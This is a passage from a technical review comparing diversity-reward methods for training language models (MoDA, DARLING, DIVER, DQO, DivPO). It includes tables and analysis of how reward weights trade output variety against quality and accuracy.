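With both settings at 1, the gain from being different is 0.29. Reducing $\gamma$ to 0.1 raises it to 1.75. Chen and colleagues scaled the quality rewards to a maximum of about 1, so at the lower $\gamma$ this gain can exceed the quality reward. The table applies the formula to their settings on an instruction-following task. Distinct-1 is the share of different words in ten answers.

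| $\alpha$ | $\gamma$ | Gain from being different | Distinct-1 | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 6.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 6.56 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 6.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 6.04 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.57 | 3.44 |

Quality held up when the gain was well below 1 and collapsed when it was well above 1. The smaller differences are unreliable because the paper reports a quality of 6.56 for its default setting here but 5.92 in its main results. That gap is larger than the paper's reported improvement over training without a diversity reward, from 5.65 to 5.92.

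On grade-school mathematics, the strongest setting ($\alpha$ = 2 and $\gamma$ = 0.1) reached 63.5% accuracy on one attempt, compared with 76.7% for the same $\alpha$ and the full identity matrix. Pass@10 fell only from 92.7% to 91.3%, so a developer who measured only pass@10 would have missed most of the drop in single-attempt accuracy.

MoDA's ablations give the most direct comparison of adding and gating. Accuracy is averaged over the seven standard tests with role numbers in the prompt, and distance is measured on open-ended requests.

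| Training | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| None, with role numbers in the prompt | 56.6% | 0.145 |
| Quality reward only | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity reward only | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Adding, weight 1 | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Adding, weight 10 | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Adding, weight 100 | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| Gate, weight 100 | 71.6% | 0.257 |
| Gate, weight 100, same role in every prompt | 69.9% | 0.239 |

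Random guessing on just the four tests with two or four options would average about 18% across all seven. The models with accuracies of 5% to 11% must therefore have mostly failed to answer in a usable form. The gate prevented this failure at the same weight of 100.

The comparison gives only limited support for gating over adding the diversity reward. Adding it with a weight of 1 also worked, and the researchers tested no weights between 1 and 10, where a better setting might lie. Using one role throughout gave almost the same distance, so the separate roles contributed little. The gated model's distance of 0.257 is only about half the 0.482 in the main results, probably because the ablation models trained for two passes through the data and the main model for four.

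### What produces the useful variety?

The diversity reward contributes something that the quality reward doesn't. Training MoDA on quality alone left the model's distance at its original level, and DARLING's count was more than twice that of the matching GRPO run. The DIVER paper also tested diversity without rewarding it. The researchers generated twice as many answers as they needed, then trained one model on the more varied half and another on the less varied half. The first model scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics and 2.6 points higher on other subjects. They didn't train a third model on a random half, so the result could mean either that variety helps or that unusually uniform groups hurt.

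How much a KL penalty helps depends on its price relative to the diversity reward. At the theoretical optimum of DQO's objective, before the researchers add the identity matrix, the probability of a group of answers is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:k})\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i r_i\Big)\det(L)^{\alpha/\beta}$$

Two sensible answers with a cosine similarity of 0.95 have a determinant of about 0.1. Replacing one of them with unrelated gibberish raises the determinant to 1. If the gibberish is a million times less likely under the reference model and $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the tenfold gain in diversity can't make up for its improbability. If $\beta$ is a tenth of $\alpha$, the gain becomes more than ten billionfold, so only a low reward for quality can keep the gibberish out.

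The experiments suggest that a KL penalty is neither enough nor always necessary. MoDA's recipe includes one, but the diversity-only model still collapsed. DIVER has none and stayed accurate as long as only correct answers earned the bonus. In DivPO's keyword experiment, changing the strength of DPO's penalty never gave as much variety as DivPO at the same quality.

Much of the variety also existed before these methods were applied. DARLING's 5.49 different answers are only slightly more than the original 8-billion-parameter model's 5.28, so at that size it mainly improved quality without the usual loss of variety. With the 70-billion-parameter model, it increased variety more clearly, from 2.95 different answers before training to 4.26. DARLING also did more than preserve variety in mathematics, where its pass@128 was almost 11 points above the original model's. The original model may still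 have been able to produce some of those solutions, but too rarely for them to appear in 128 attempts.
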